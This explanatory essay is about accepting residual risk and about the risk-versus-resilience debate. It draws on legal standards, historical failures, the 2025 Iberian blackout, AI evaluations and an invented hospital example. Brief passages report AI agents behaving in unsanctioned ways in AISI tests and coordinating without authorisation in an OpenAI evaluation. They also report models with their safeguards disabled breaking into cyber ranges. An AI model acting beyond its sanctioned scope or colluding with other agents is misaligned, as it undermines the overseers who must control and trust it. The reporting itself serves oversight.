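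"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it. The Health and Safety Executive applies this test to risks below its upper limits, and usually stops asking for further reductions once the risk of death is around 1 in a million a year. As controls get cheaper, employers have to reduce risk further to meet the test. Its weakness is that neither the court nor the regulator fixed a number for "grossly", so the factor of three in the table is the board's own choice. With a factor of 1.4, the board would have accepted the risk. The organisation that has to pay also usually supplies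 the cost estimate.

Weighing risk against benefit removes the extra factor, so the board can spend its £60,000 wherever it saves the most function-days, which may be on nurses. The criterion suits medicine particularly well when one patient gets both the benefit of a drug and its side effects. It works less well for the records service, because the hospital keeps the £60,000 while patients bear the outages.

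Comparing a system with its alternatives avoids having to judge what absolute level of risk is acceptable. French railway engineers use a version of this method, which requires a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as an equivalent one already in service. The invented hospital seems to pass, since its analysts put the chance of losing the records service at 0.20 a year, and 3 in 10 similar hospitals lose theirs. But the 3 in 10 includes losses from every cause, while the 0.20 covers only the causes the analysts listed. Comparing a new system's analysis with an old system's record therefore tends to make the new one look safer than it is.

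AI companies use the comparison too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes with approval that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given what other developers have already released. The added risk alone would be a poor guide, because ten companies could each add little to what the other nine are doing and still create a large risk together.

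### What the rules require

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, applies to the manufacturer of the hospital's infusion pumps, not to the hospital. The current edition, from 2019, sets no acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's top management must set a policy for choosing criteria for acceptable risk, and each device must have a plan that states them, including criteria for cases where nobody can estimate the probability of harm.

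After applying controls, the manufacturer evaluates each residual risk. If a risk doesn't meet the acceptability criteria and further control isn't practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. If they don't, the manufacturer must change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device. The manufacturer must then judge the overall residual risk, which is all the remaining risks together, and tell users about the significant ones. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must watch for hazards it had not recognised and for accepted risks that are no longer acceptable.

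The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter than ISO 14971 in one respect. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and this requirement does not mention cost. A pump maker that left a risk in place because the fix was expensive might meet its own criteria under ISO 14971 and still break the regulation.

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses a similar structure for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that triages emergency patients. Under Article 9 the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must adopt measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't set a criterion or specify who judges, so in practice the provider judges first and a regulator may disagree later. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks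 through design as far as technically feasible. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but it considers unidentified risks only later, when it evaluates data collected after the system goes on the market.

The Act as passed would have applied Article 9 to triage software from 2 August 2026, and to AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates are no longer reliable.

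The duties on the most capable general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Of these four texts, the code comes closest to setting out the whole decision. A company that signs its safety chapter defines its own measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and controls. It proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. It then gives the EU's AI Office its reasons, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

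### How acceptance goes wrong

People often treat a list of controls as if it were an estimate of the remaining risk. Slotnick describes executives who see a risk marked "mitigated" and stop asking how much of it remains. He recommends that a risk register, the table an organisation uses to track its risks, have separate columns for the risk before controls, the controls, the residual risk and its owner. His argument is based on experience rather than data, but cases that fit it are easy to find.

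A control may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed such a failure in August 2026. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Contractors may be less likely than the public to want such a weapon, but a risk register that gave the filters full credit would still have been wrong about 133 million conversations.

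Acceptance also goes wrong when the person who accepts the risk doesn't bear the harm. A developer who builds behind a levee sells the houses and leaves, and the buyers bear any flood damage. Fines and liability move some of the cost back, but only after the harm, and only if the developer still exists. This mismatch is one justification for the Health and Safety Executive's stricter limit on risk to the public, who usually have less choice about a risk than workers and get less in return.

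Small accepted risks can also add up. Suppose forty departments of the invented hospital each accept a risk with a 1 in 100 chance a year of costing emergency care three function-days, which meets a limit of 1 in 100. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33 per cent. The expected loss is 1.2 function-days a year, more than the 0.73 that the analysts first calculated for power failure, ransomware and flood combined. The board can cap the total, perhaps at 1.5 function-days a year, and count each new acceptance against the cap. That only works if someone keeps a single register for the whole hospital.

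An organisation can also accept the same risk repeatedly. After the Space Shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a seal in a booster rocket. Managers accepted the damage then and again when it recurred. Each safe return made the damage look more ordinary, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). By 1985 the seal was under a formal launch constraint, but managers waived it flight after flight, including for Challenger's last. A condition for reopening a decision is useless if the people who accepted the risk can waive it every time.

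### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Comparisons are hardest when the estimate is close to the criterion. Anthropic faced such a comparison in 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects its AI to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. Meeting the threshold is an early warning and doesn't in itself mean that the risk is unacceptable, so it works much like the hospital's conditions for reopening the question.

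Anthropic wrote in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

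In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly two than as below two. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate about its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. Readers would need to know both to decide whether the models had crossed the threshold.

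In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with more data, it was unclear whether the speedup was above or below two. With that much uncertainty, a threshold of exactly two can't work as an early warning unless the company adds a margin, for instance by treating a central estimate of 1.5 as crossing it.

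Anthropic partly agrees with METR. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models have shown. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, so the announcement is not an admission that the August report was wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met the threshold.

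Anthropic sets the threshold, estimates the risk and decides what to do about it, while the public bears much of that risk. METR's review is therefore an important check, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since a faster race could itself add risk. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the estimate, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

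## Looking for threats that nobody has listed

The contractor's remote connection was the weakness that dominated the invented hospital's estimate. The contractor's staff used it every day, and the hospital's engineers had set up the exemptions, but nobody had put these facts together and written them down. Other missing threats are harder to find, and which method can find them depends on how much anyone knows about them.

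### Grades of ignorance

Other people sometimes know about a threat that the assessor doesn't. A nurse may know that the door to the medicine store doesn't lock, or another hospital may already have had the same model of pump fail. The assessor has to hear from them, so reporting systems matter most for threats of this kind.

Sometimes people know the kind of threat but not the details. British planners had expected a pandemic for decades, but they planned mainly for influenza, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. People who know the kind of threat can search for particular cases by scanning for early signs or by asking skilled testers to attack the system.

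Some threats are unknown to everyone. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the gases didn't burn or poison people. Nobody knew that they could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry in 1974. Scientists then knew about the threat, but the size of the hole over Antarctica still surprised them in 1985. British scientists found the hole because they had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s for other reasons. Nobody can search directly for a threat that nobody can describe, so an organisation can only watch for unexpected measurements and prepare to lose a function without knowing what the cause will be. The risk researcher Seth Baum argues that few threats are wholly unknown in this sense.

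The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven also includes threats that analysts have listed but dismissed as too unlikely to matter. The hospital can find these threats by rereading its list.

### Near misses and incident reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance let them fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

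Partly in response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. Without that protection, the people who know most about a near miss would have good reason to keep quiet.

Sharing reports helps most with rare events. Suppose a pump fault has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing at any given hospital in a year. A single hospital would see it once every fifty years on average. Among fifty hospitals that share reports, the chance that at least one sees the fault in a given year is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent.

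People can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't, apparently because they took a lucky escape as evidence of safety. The Space Shuttle's managers treated the eroded seals similarly. A near-miss report is only useful if someone asks what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

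Organisations that test AI have begun to publish their own incident reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a technical report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents in its own tests, which covered seven models over 122 runs. In August 2026 METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July had acted together in ways its designers had not planned for.

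### Testing without a script

An ordinary security test checks controls against a list of known attacks. In open-ended adversarial testing, the organisation gives testers a goal, such as changing one patient's prescription, and lets them choose how to achieve it. A tester at the invented hospital might ring the contractor's help desk and ask for a new password, an attack that no test of the message filter would include.

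AISI's simulated company networks include both kinds of test. AISI built a weak path into its earlier networks for AI models to find, but planted none in Zero Energy, its hardest network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

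According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into an AISI network without human help and used attack paths that nobody had deliberately placed there. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. The models also built or repaired tools and ran experiments, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

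The result is limited as a forecast of real attacks because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It is stronger evidence that lists of weaknesses are incomplete, because specialists had tried to leave no way in and the models found one every time.

The hospital could also test its own network with GPT-6.2 Astra, if it could get the model with its safeguards off. The median run cost $168, so a dozen runs against a copy of the network would cost about $2,000. Even if every run failed, that would be weak evidence that the network was secure. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and anyone who had tested that network only with Sol might have concluded that it was secure.

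### How quickly an estimate goes stale

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of emerging threats, for example in research papers and incident statistics. The International Risk Governance Center recommends acting early on slow-moving threats but warns that their first signs can be almost impossible to notice (guidelines cited in Linkov, Trump and Hynes, 2019, *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*).

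The hacking ability of AI models was much easier to spot because AISI had tracked it since 2023, but AISI's estimates still went out of date within months. AISI measures the length of task, in human expert time, that models complete 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

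Models beat the simulated networks, known as ranges, just as quickly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026, on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI wrote then that it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. By 1 December, less than eight months after the first success, AISI had reported that models had beaten Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

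The invented hospital's board accepted its risk under a limit of 0.25 successful attacks a year, with an estimate of 0.22. Suppose the attackers start using better models, and each control now lets through 30 per cent of ordinary attacks instead of 10. There are still 20 attacks a year, and 1 per cent of them still use the contractor's connection. The expected number of successes becomes

$$\lambda = 20\,[\,0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.3^3\,] \approx 0.73$$

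The risk has more than tripled although the hospital has changed nothing. This might not meet any of the board's conditions for reopening its decision. The review date may be months away, the contractor is the same, and the number of attacks hasn't doubled, because attackers have become more skilled rather than more numerous. The board should add a condition about attackers' ability, such as a published test in which a model defeats network defences like the hospital's. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

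### Working back from a lost function

A list that goes out of date in months is a poor basis for planning, so some planners start with the outcome instead of the threat. In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a bad event, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates its losses. In a reverse stress test, it picks an outcome, such as being unable to pay its depositors, and works back to the events that could cause it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommended the method in 2009, after the financial crisis, as a way to uncover hidden risks and interactions between risks. Engineers had been working backward in this way since the 1960s with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it.

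Analysts at the invented hospital would start by supposing that emergency care has stopped for two days. They would then list what the service needs, how long it can manage without each item, and what could make that item unavailable for longer. The answers below are also invented.

| Need | Emergency care can manage without it for | What could remove it for longer | Already on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
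| Mains electricity | 24 hours, on generator fuel | Regional blackout, roads closed to fuel lorries | Only short power failures |
| Water | 6 hours | Burst main, contamination at the treatment works | No |
| Medical oxygen | 36 hours | Supplier failure, more patients than the pipes can serve | No |
| Laboratory results | 2 hours | Burst pipe, failed software update | No |
| Half of the nurses | 0 hours | Epidemic, strike, heavy snow | No |

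The next step is to look for a single event that could take away several things the hospital needs at once. If the generator, the laboratory and the oxygen controls are all in the basement, the flood that the hospital has already listed would disable all three, and moving the generator upstairs would still leave the other two exposed.

People filling in the third column can only list causes they can imagine. The second column doesn't depend on imagining a cause, because the generator has fuel for 24 hours whatever causes the power cut. Linkov, Trump and Hynes call this way of planning "threat agnostic". It assumes that some threat will eventually disrupt the system, without trying to identify which, and aims to be ready even for events that have never happened.

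### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from grid operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to several weaknesses that combined to let the voltage rise too far, not to a single root cause. Excessive voltage had never before blacked out a European grid.

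Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth through a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it to lower the voltage, and so can devices called shunt reactors. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less whenever their output fell. Some conventional power stations didn't follow their reactive-power targets as closely as the rules required, and lost no money as a result. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand.

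In the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency on the grid twice began to swing. The operators damped the swings with measures that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed in advance. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the voltage had been low during the swings. By 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch in the rest.

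At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer tripped in Granada, disconnecting 355 megawatts of supply that had also been absorbing reactive power. At 12:33:16 another 727 megawatts was lost in Badajoz, and a second later 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further, and protection systems disconnected more plants. By 12:33:19 the peninsula had fallen out of step with the rest of continental Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Voltage was lost completely 33 seconds after the loss in Granada, at 12:33:30, according to a Spanish government committee's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

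Both countries had automatic defences that cut customers off when the frequency drops, which is the right response when there is too little generation. The defences worked as designed but did not help, because the problem was high voltage, and cutting off demand reduces the load on the lines and raises the voltage further. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that its defence system could not isolate an incident of this kind.

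Whether anyone had foreseen the failure depends on how the failure is defined. No similar cascade had ever blacked out the continental grid. Digital Substation reports that routine security calculations that morning had found the grid secure. Such calculations usually test whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or generator, but in this event many generators disconnected for the same reason.

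But specialists knew about most of the conditions that contributed to the Iberian blackout. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability, and that the operator planned to start using it in late 2025. Its slides also chart the hours in which voltage exceeded 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in Portugal. Spain allowed 435 kilovolts, and Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* points out that generators could already disconnect at 435 or 440, which left almost no margin. There may also have been a near miss, since S&P Global's *Spain blackout probe to focus on reasons for overvoltage* (2025) mentions Spanish media reports of an earlier incident on 22 April.

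The blackout was therefore a threat of a kind people knew about, though not in detail. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but a reverse stress test that started from "the whole peninsula has lost power" would have had a fair chance of identifying voltage problems as a possible cause. ENTSO-E's panel says the remedies were already technically feasible.

Restoring power after the blackout did not depend on anyone having foreseen its cause. The Spanish committee reports that the authorities declared an electricity crisis under an existing preparedness plan because the loss of load had passed a threshold, which applies whatever the cause. According to Balkan Green Energy News, operators began restoring power at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, by restarting hydropower plants that can start without outside electricity (a black start). Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout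 2025* (2025) reports that some first attempts failed, but eight separate areas had power by 15:30. According to Red Eléctrica, the connection to France was also crucial. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

The Portugal News (2026) reports that the panel called the restoration of power rapid for an unprecedented collapse. The panel also recommended improving black-start capability, testing and communication, so the plans could have been better. At the invented hospital, 24 hours of generator fuel would have covered the whole outage, provided the generator started.

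### What a threat-agnostic plan misses

The Iberian restart plans worked even though the cause of the blackout was unforeseen, but they depended on the grid's equipment still working. Most of it was presumably intact, because the generators had disconnected to avoid damage. If sabotage or a solar storm had destroyed many large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, the plans would have done little for the areas those transformers served.

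The hypothetical hospital's paper forms have the same limit. They help when the records service stops, but if an attacker quietly changes the doses in the records, the service keeps running, nobody switches to the forms, and patients get the wrong doses. The plan also doesn't cover gradual losses, such as losing two nurses a month without ever having a day bad enough to count as an emergency.

Resilience measures, like controls tuned to a list of threats, can leave a system more brittle when a different shock arrives, as Linkov, Trump and Hynes acknowledge. A version of their paper that the OECD later published under the same title gives the example of investment markets. Investors adapt to outside shocks, but each also has good reason to take slightly riskier trades, until enough of those trades fail together to cause a recession. At the hospital, keeping every record in one well-protected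 copy shortens recovery from a burst pipe, but an attacker then has only one copy to corrupt.

Analysts can reduce the problem by running the reverse stress test several times, each with a different kind of loss. Emergency care might stop, continue with wrong information, decline over a year, or face three times its usual number of patients. The useful preparation for wrong information is to compare a sample of records with an offline copy every day. The paper forms can't replace this check.

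## Choosing whether to assess resilience separately from risk

The hypothetical hospital now has a table of scenarios, which starts with threats and gives the estimated likelihood of each, and a reverse stress test, which starts with emergency care and identifies what that service can't do without. The board could give both analyses to one team, or treat risk and resilience as separate subjects with their own staff, methods and budgets. Specialists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether to separate them.

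Linkov, Trump and Keisler argue for separation in a 2018 letter to *Nature*, *Risk and resilience must be independently managed*. A university catalogue lists the same letter as *Don't conflate risk and resilience*. The first title is about who does what and the second is about what the words mean, so the hospital could accept either claim and reject the other.

### The case for separation

Risk assessment needs defined threats. Linkov, Florin and Trump (2018), in *An Introduction to 2nd Volume of the Resource Guide on Resilience*, call it the gold standard where data are plentiful and people understand the threats well. They argue that in large interconnected systems, analysts lack the data to complete the assessment, and nobody has the expertise to identify every threat that might spread from one part to another.

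A resilience analyst can start without the list, as the hospital's analysts did in the reverse stress test. Linkov and his co-authors use hurricanes as their example. A government can't afford to prepare every mile of coast for a Category 5 storm, but it can find out which parts of the system would cause the greatest loss if they went offline, and prepare to protect and restore those.

Risk management and resilience work also happen at different times. In their OECD chapter, Linkov and colleagues count efforts to prevent or absorb a threat as risk management, and recovery after the shock as resilience. They object to definitions of resilience that include absorbing a shock, such as the National Research Council's, because these mix risk back into resilience. In a lecture reported in Climate Foresight's *From risk to resilience*, Linkov also recommended different methods for the two, probabilistic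 assessment for risk and network science for resilience. Network science represents a system as points joined by links, so analysts can study how a failure at one point spreads to others.

Assessing resilience separately might also keep recovery from being neglected. Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent concede in *Resilience* that traditional risk analysis can include recovery, for example by estimating the chance that a system will be working again by a certain time. But they say recovery isn't necessarily the main focus, and attention tends to go to more likely and more immediate dangers.

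An assessment that counts only listed threats can undervalue recovery. When the hospital's records service goes down, its offline copies cut the loss from ten function-days to four. For the 0.22 successful attacks a year that the analysts listed, the copies save about 1.3 function-days a year. The analysts also estimated about 0.13 losses a year from unlisted causes. If the copies work equally well against those, they save another 0.8 function-days a year, so a board that looked only at the list would miss more than a third of their value.

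Financial pressures can have the same effect. Milkau, in *Operational resilience as a new concept and extension of operational risk management*, points out that redundancy in a bank requires extra investment, conflicts with the drive to minimise buffers, and may pay off only long after the usual reporting period. He nevertheless wants banks to build resilience into their existing risk management. NSI (2018), an American research company, goes further in its slides, stating that more investment in risk reduction and security will bring only marginal returns. That can't be true everywhere, since the hospital's fix to the contractor's connection would nearly halve successful attacks.

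### The reply from risk science

In *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and Resilience*, Terje Aven (2021) rejects the definition of risk that this division relies on. He criticises a "resilience school" that treats risk as the change in a critical function after an event but leaves out the recovery. He argues that this conflicts with everyday speech, common practice in risk assessment and current risk science. For example, suppose two climbers each have a 1 in 100 chance of breaking a leg. One would walk again in six weeks, but the other is far from any hospital and would be lame for life. Most people would say the second climber runs the greater risk, although the accident and its probability are the same.

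Aven and Thekdi, in *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, put the idea in symbols:

$$\text{Risk} = (A, C, U) = (A, U) + (C, U \mid A)$$

Here $A$ stands for the events that might occur, $C$ for their consequences and $U$ for the uncertainty about both. The plus sign means "combined with", not addition. $(A, U)$ is about which events will happen, and $(C, U \mid A)$ is about what follows once an event has happened. Aven and Thekdi identify the second term with resilience, so in their view a hospital that learns to recover faster has reduced its risk.

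If resilience is already part of risk, a shift from risk to resilience makes no sense. Aven (2019), in *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience*, concludes that the call can only mean that organisations should give more priority to improving resilience. In a University of Stavanger podcast, he says that statements about addressing resilience "beyond risk" are meaningless, and calls it unfortunate that a school of resilience has developed somewhat in parallel to risk science.

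Aven agrees with the other side that redundancy can help even when no one knows which events will occur. He doesn't insist on precise probabilities, and thinks a statement such as "not likely, but the evidence is weak" is better than nothing. But he objects that no organisation can afford to improve everything. Aven and Thekdi imagine a system that copes with one event but not with another, extremely improbable one. An arrangement that helped it cope with the second event would greatly improve its resilience to that event but hardly change its risk. Managers might still want the arrangement, but they should know how little it would change the risk before they pay for it.

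The hospital has the same problem. Its reverse stress test showed that emergency care can manage for six hours without water and for two without laboratory results. Suppose the hospital can afford either a water tank or a second laboratory in another building. The laboratory has the shorter time, but the tank is the better buy if the laboratory almost never stops for more than two hours and the water fails for a day every few years. So the hospital needs to know roughly how often it loses each one. It doesn't need to know why, since a record of past interruptions to the water supply includes every cause. Both schools could accept such a probability, because it is the probability of the loss, whatever the cause.

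Aven and Thekdi are less convincing when they say that a system can still count as resilient if it copes badly with an improbable event. Linkov's side distrusts such judgements of improbability. NASA's managers put the chance of a Shuttle accident at 1 in 100,000, and by this reasoning they could have called a spacecraft resilient even if it had no crew escape system.

### Trade-offs that separate teams can miss

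Logan, Aven, Guikema and Flage (2022) argue in *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience* that calls to manage risk and resilience separately rest on outdated ideas about risk science, and that problems such as climate change require people to find balances and synergies. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the paper, only joint management can use resources efficiently, because measures taken before and after an event both affect its consequences and depend heavily on each other.

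Suppose the invented hospital halves the attacks through the contractor's connection by closing it outside office hours. Successful attacks fall from 0.22 to 0.12 a year, and the security team reports a success. But the contractor's engineers also used that connection to repair the records service at night, so the average loss per outage rises from four function-days to six. This includes outages from unlisted causes, which happen about 0.13 times a year. The expected loss therefore rises slightly, from (0.22 + 0.13) × 4 = 1.4 function-days a year to (0.12 + 0.13) × 6 = 1.5. Neither the security team nor the recovery team could see this increase from its own figures alone.

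Recovery measures can also change how likely an event is. In *Risk‐Resilience Feedback to Assure Critical Societal Functions*, Chatterjee, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical supply chain with two suppliers. If one is well protected, attackers may turn to the other. Backup resources at the protected supplier and extra capacity at a processing plant then keep customers supplied. The researchers argue that good robustness and recovery measures can reduce the likelihood of a threat as well as vulnerability and consequences. This seems plausible for ransomware, because criminals have less reason to attack a hospital that can restore its records without paying. The supply chain example doesn't measure this effect, though, and the researchers write that the interaction between risk and resilience is "not a fully solved problem".

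### What the definitions settle

Much of the quarrel is about words. The table applies three definitions to measures at the invented hospital.

| Measure | Linkov and colleagues, OECD chapter | National Research Council | Aven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter | Risk | Preparation, at most | Risk |
| Backup generator | Risk, because it absorbs the shock | Resilience | Resilience, and so also risk |
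| Offline copies of records | Resilience | Resilience | Resilience, and so also risk |

Even under one definition of resilience, whether a measure counts as resilience or prevention can depend on how the analyst defines the event. If the event is "the grid fails", a hospital's backup generator limits the consequences, and Aven would call that resilience. If the event is "the hospital loses power", the same generator makes the event less likely, so it counts as prevention.

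*The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Facing Threats* (2021) reports interviews in which experts disagreed on how to use nine such concepts. Aven's usage, which treats resilience as part of risk, fits this report's definition of risk better, because Kaplan and Garrick's damage $x_i$ can include how long a loss lasts. An organisation can still assess resilience separately, just as hospitals have separate surgical departments although surgery is part of medicine.

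### Baum's comparison

*Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) finds the risk and resilience approaches about equally suitable for all four kinds of threat in its title, although people have sometimes preferred resilience for them.

Baum (2018) argues in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* that neither a risk analysis nor a resilience analysis is possible if a threat is completely unknown, but that people usually have at least some information. They can also usually put a rough number on a threat that seems unquantifiable. Systemic threats affect several parts of a system or several systems at once. Some risk analysts examine one component at a time, but so do some resilience analysts, and Baum blames poor practice for this, not the approaches themselves. He also blames poor practice for the neglect of unlikely catastrophes.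 Planners who think in terms of risk don't always dismiss small probabilities. For example, Baum mentions a survey for large asteroids and comets that the US Congress and NASA set up in the 1990s, when the estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 500,000 a year.

Baum's argument about completely unknown threats seems hasty. Nobody can analyse such a threat, but the hospital can still analyse emergency care and time how long its staff can work using paper records. Baum acknowledged in 2018 that a household's stock of food, water and medical supplies can help even when the threat is unknown.

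His three cases are the plague in Venice, superintelligent AI and powerful extraterrestrials. The Venice case comes from the other side of the debate. *Risk and resilience lessons from Venice* (Linkov, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2014) argues that modern risk assessment would have failed when the Black Death reached the city in 1348, because nobody understood what caused the disease or how it spread. Instead, officials and doctors acted across the city's social, economic and transport networks, and "arguably stopped" the disease.

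*Lessons from History* (Linkov and Trump, 2019) describes measures against plague. The government appointed three guardians of public health and held people who might be infected on islands outside the old city. Doctors wore long coats and gloves and examined patients with a rod. Ships had to wait before anyone could enter the city. This practice began in Dubrovnik in 1377, and the wait grew to forty days, which gave us the word "quarantine".

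Baum replies that the Venetians knew something was spreading the disease and that it was killing many people, which is enough for a rough view of the risk. He classifies quarantine as both risk management and resilience management. Under the division in Linkov's OECD chapter, it looks more like risk management, because keeping an infected ship away prevents the shock but does not speed recovery. Quarantine also had mixed results. Linkov and Trump describe the later epidemics in Venice as relatively minor, but the plague of 1630–31 killed about a third of the city's people. The 2014 paper calls for including resilience assessment in a comprehensive risk and resilience framework, which is closer to Aven's position than the title of the 2018 letter suggests.

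Baum's other two cases are an AI and an extraterrestrial civilisation, each vastly more powerful than humanity. People know much less about these threats than the Venetians knew about theirs, but Baum can still roughly compare their probabilities, and he judges the AI more probable because people are working on building one. Resilience would be of little use against either, since people could do little to prepare to recover from such a powerful opponent. Baum concludes that lowering the probability may be more effective for such threats. His argument applies only where the gap in power is that large, so it has little bearing on accidents with weaker AI systems.

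These cases count against the idea that people should rely more on resilience the less they know about a threat, because it also matters whether the system could recover at all. The hospital is a smaller example, since staff can restore a records service in four days but can't bring back a patient who has died of a wrong dose.

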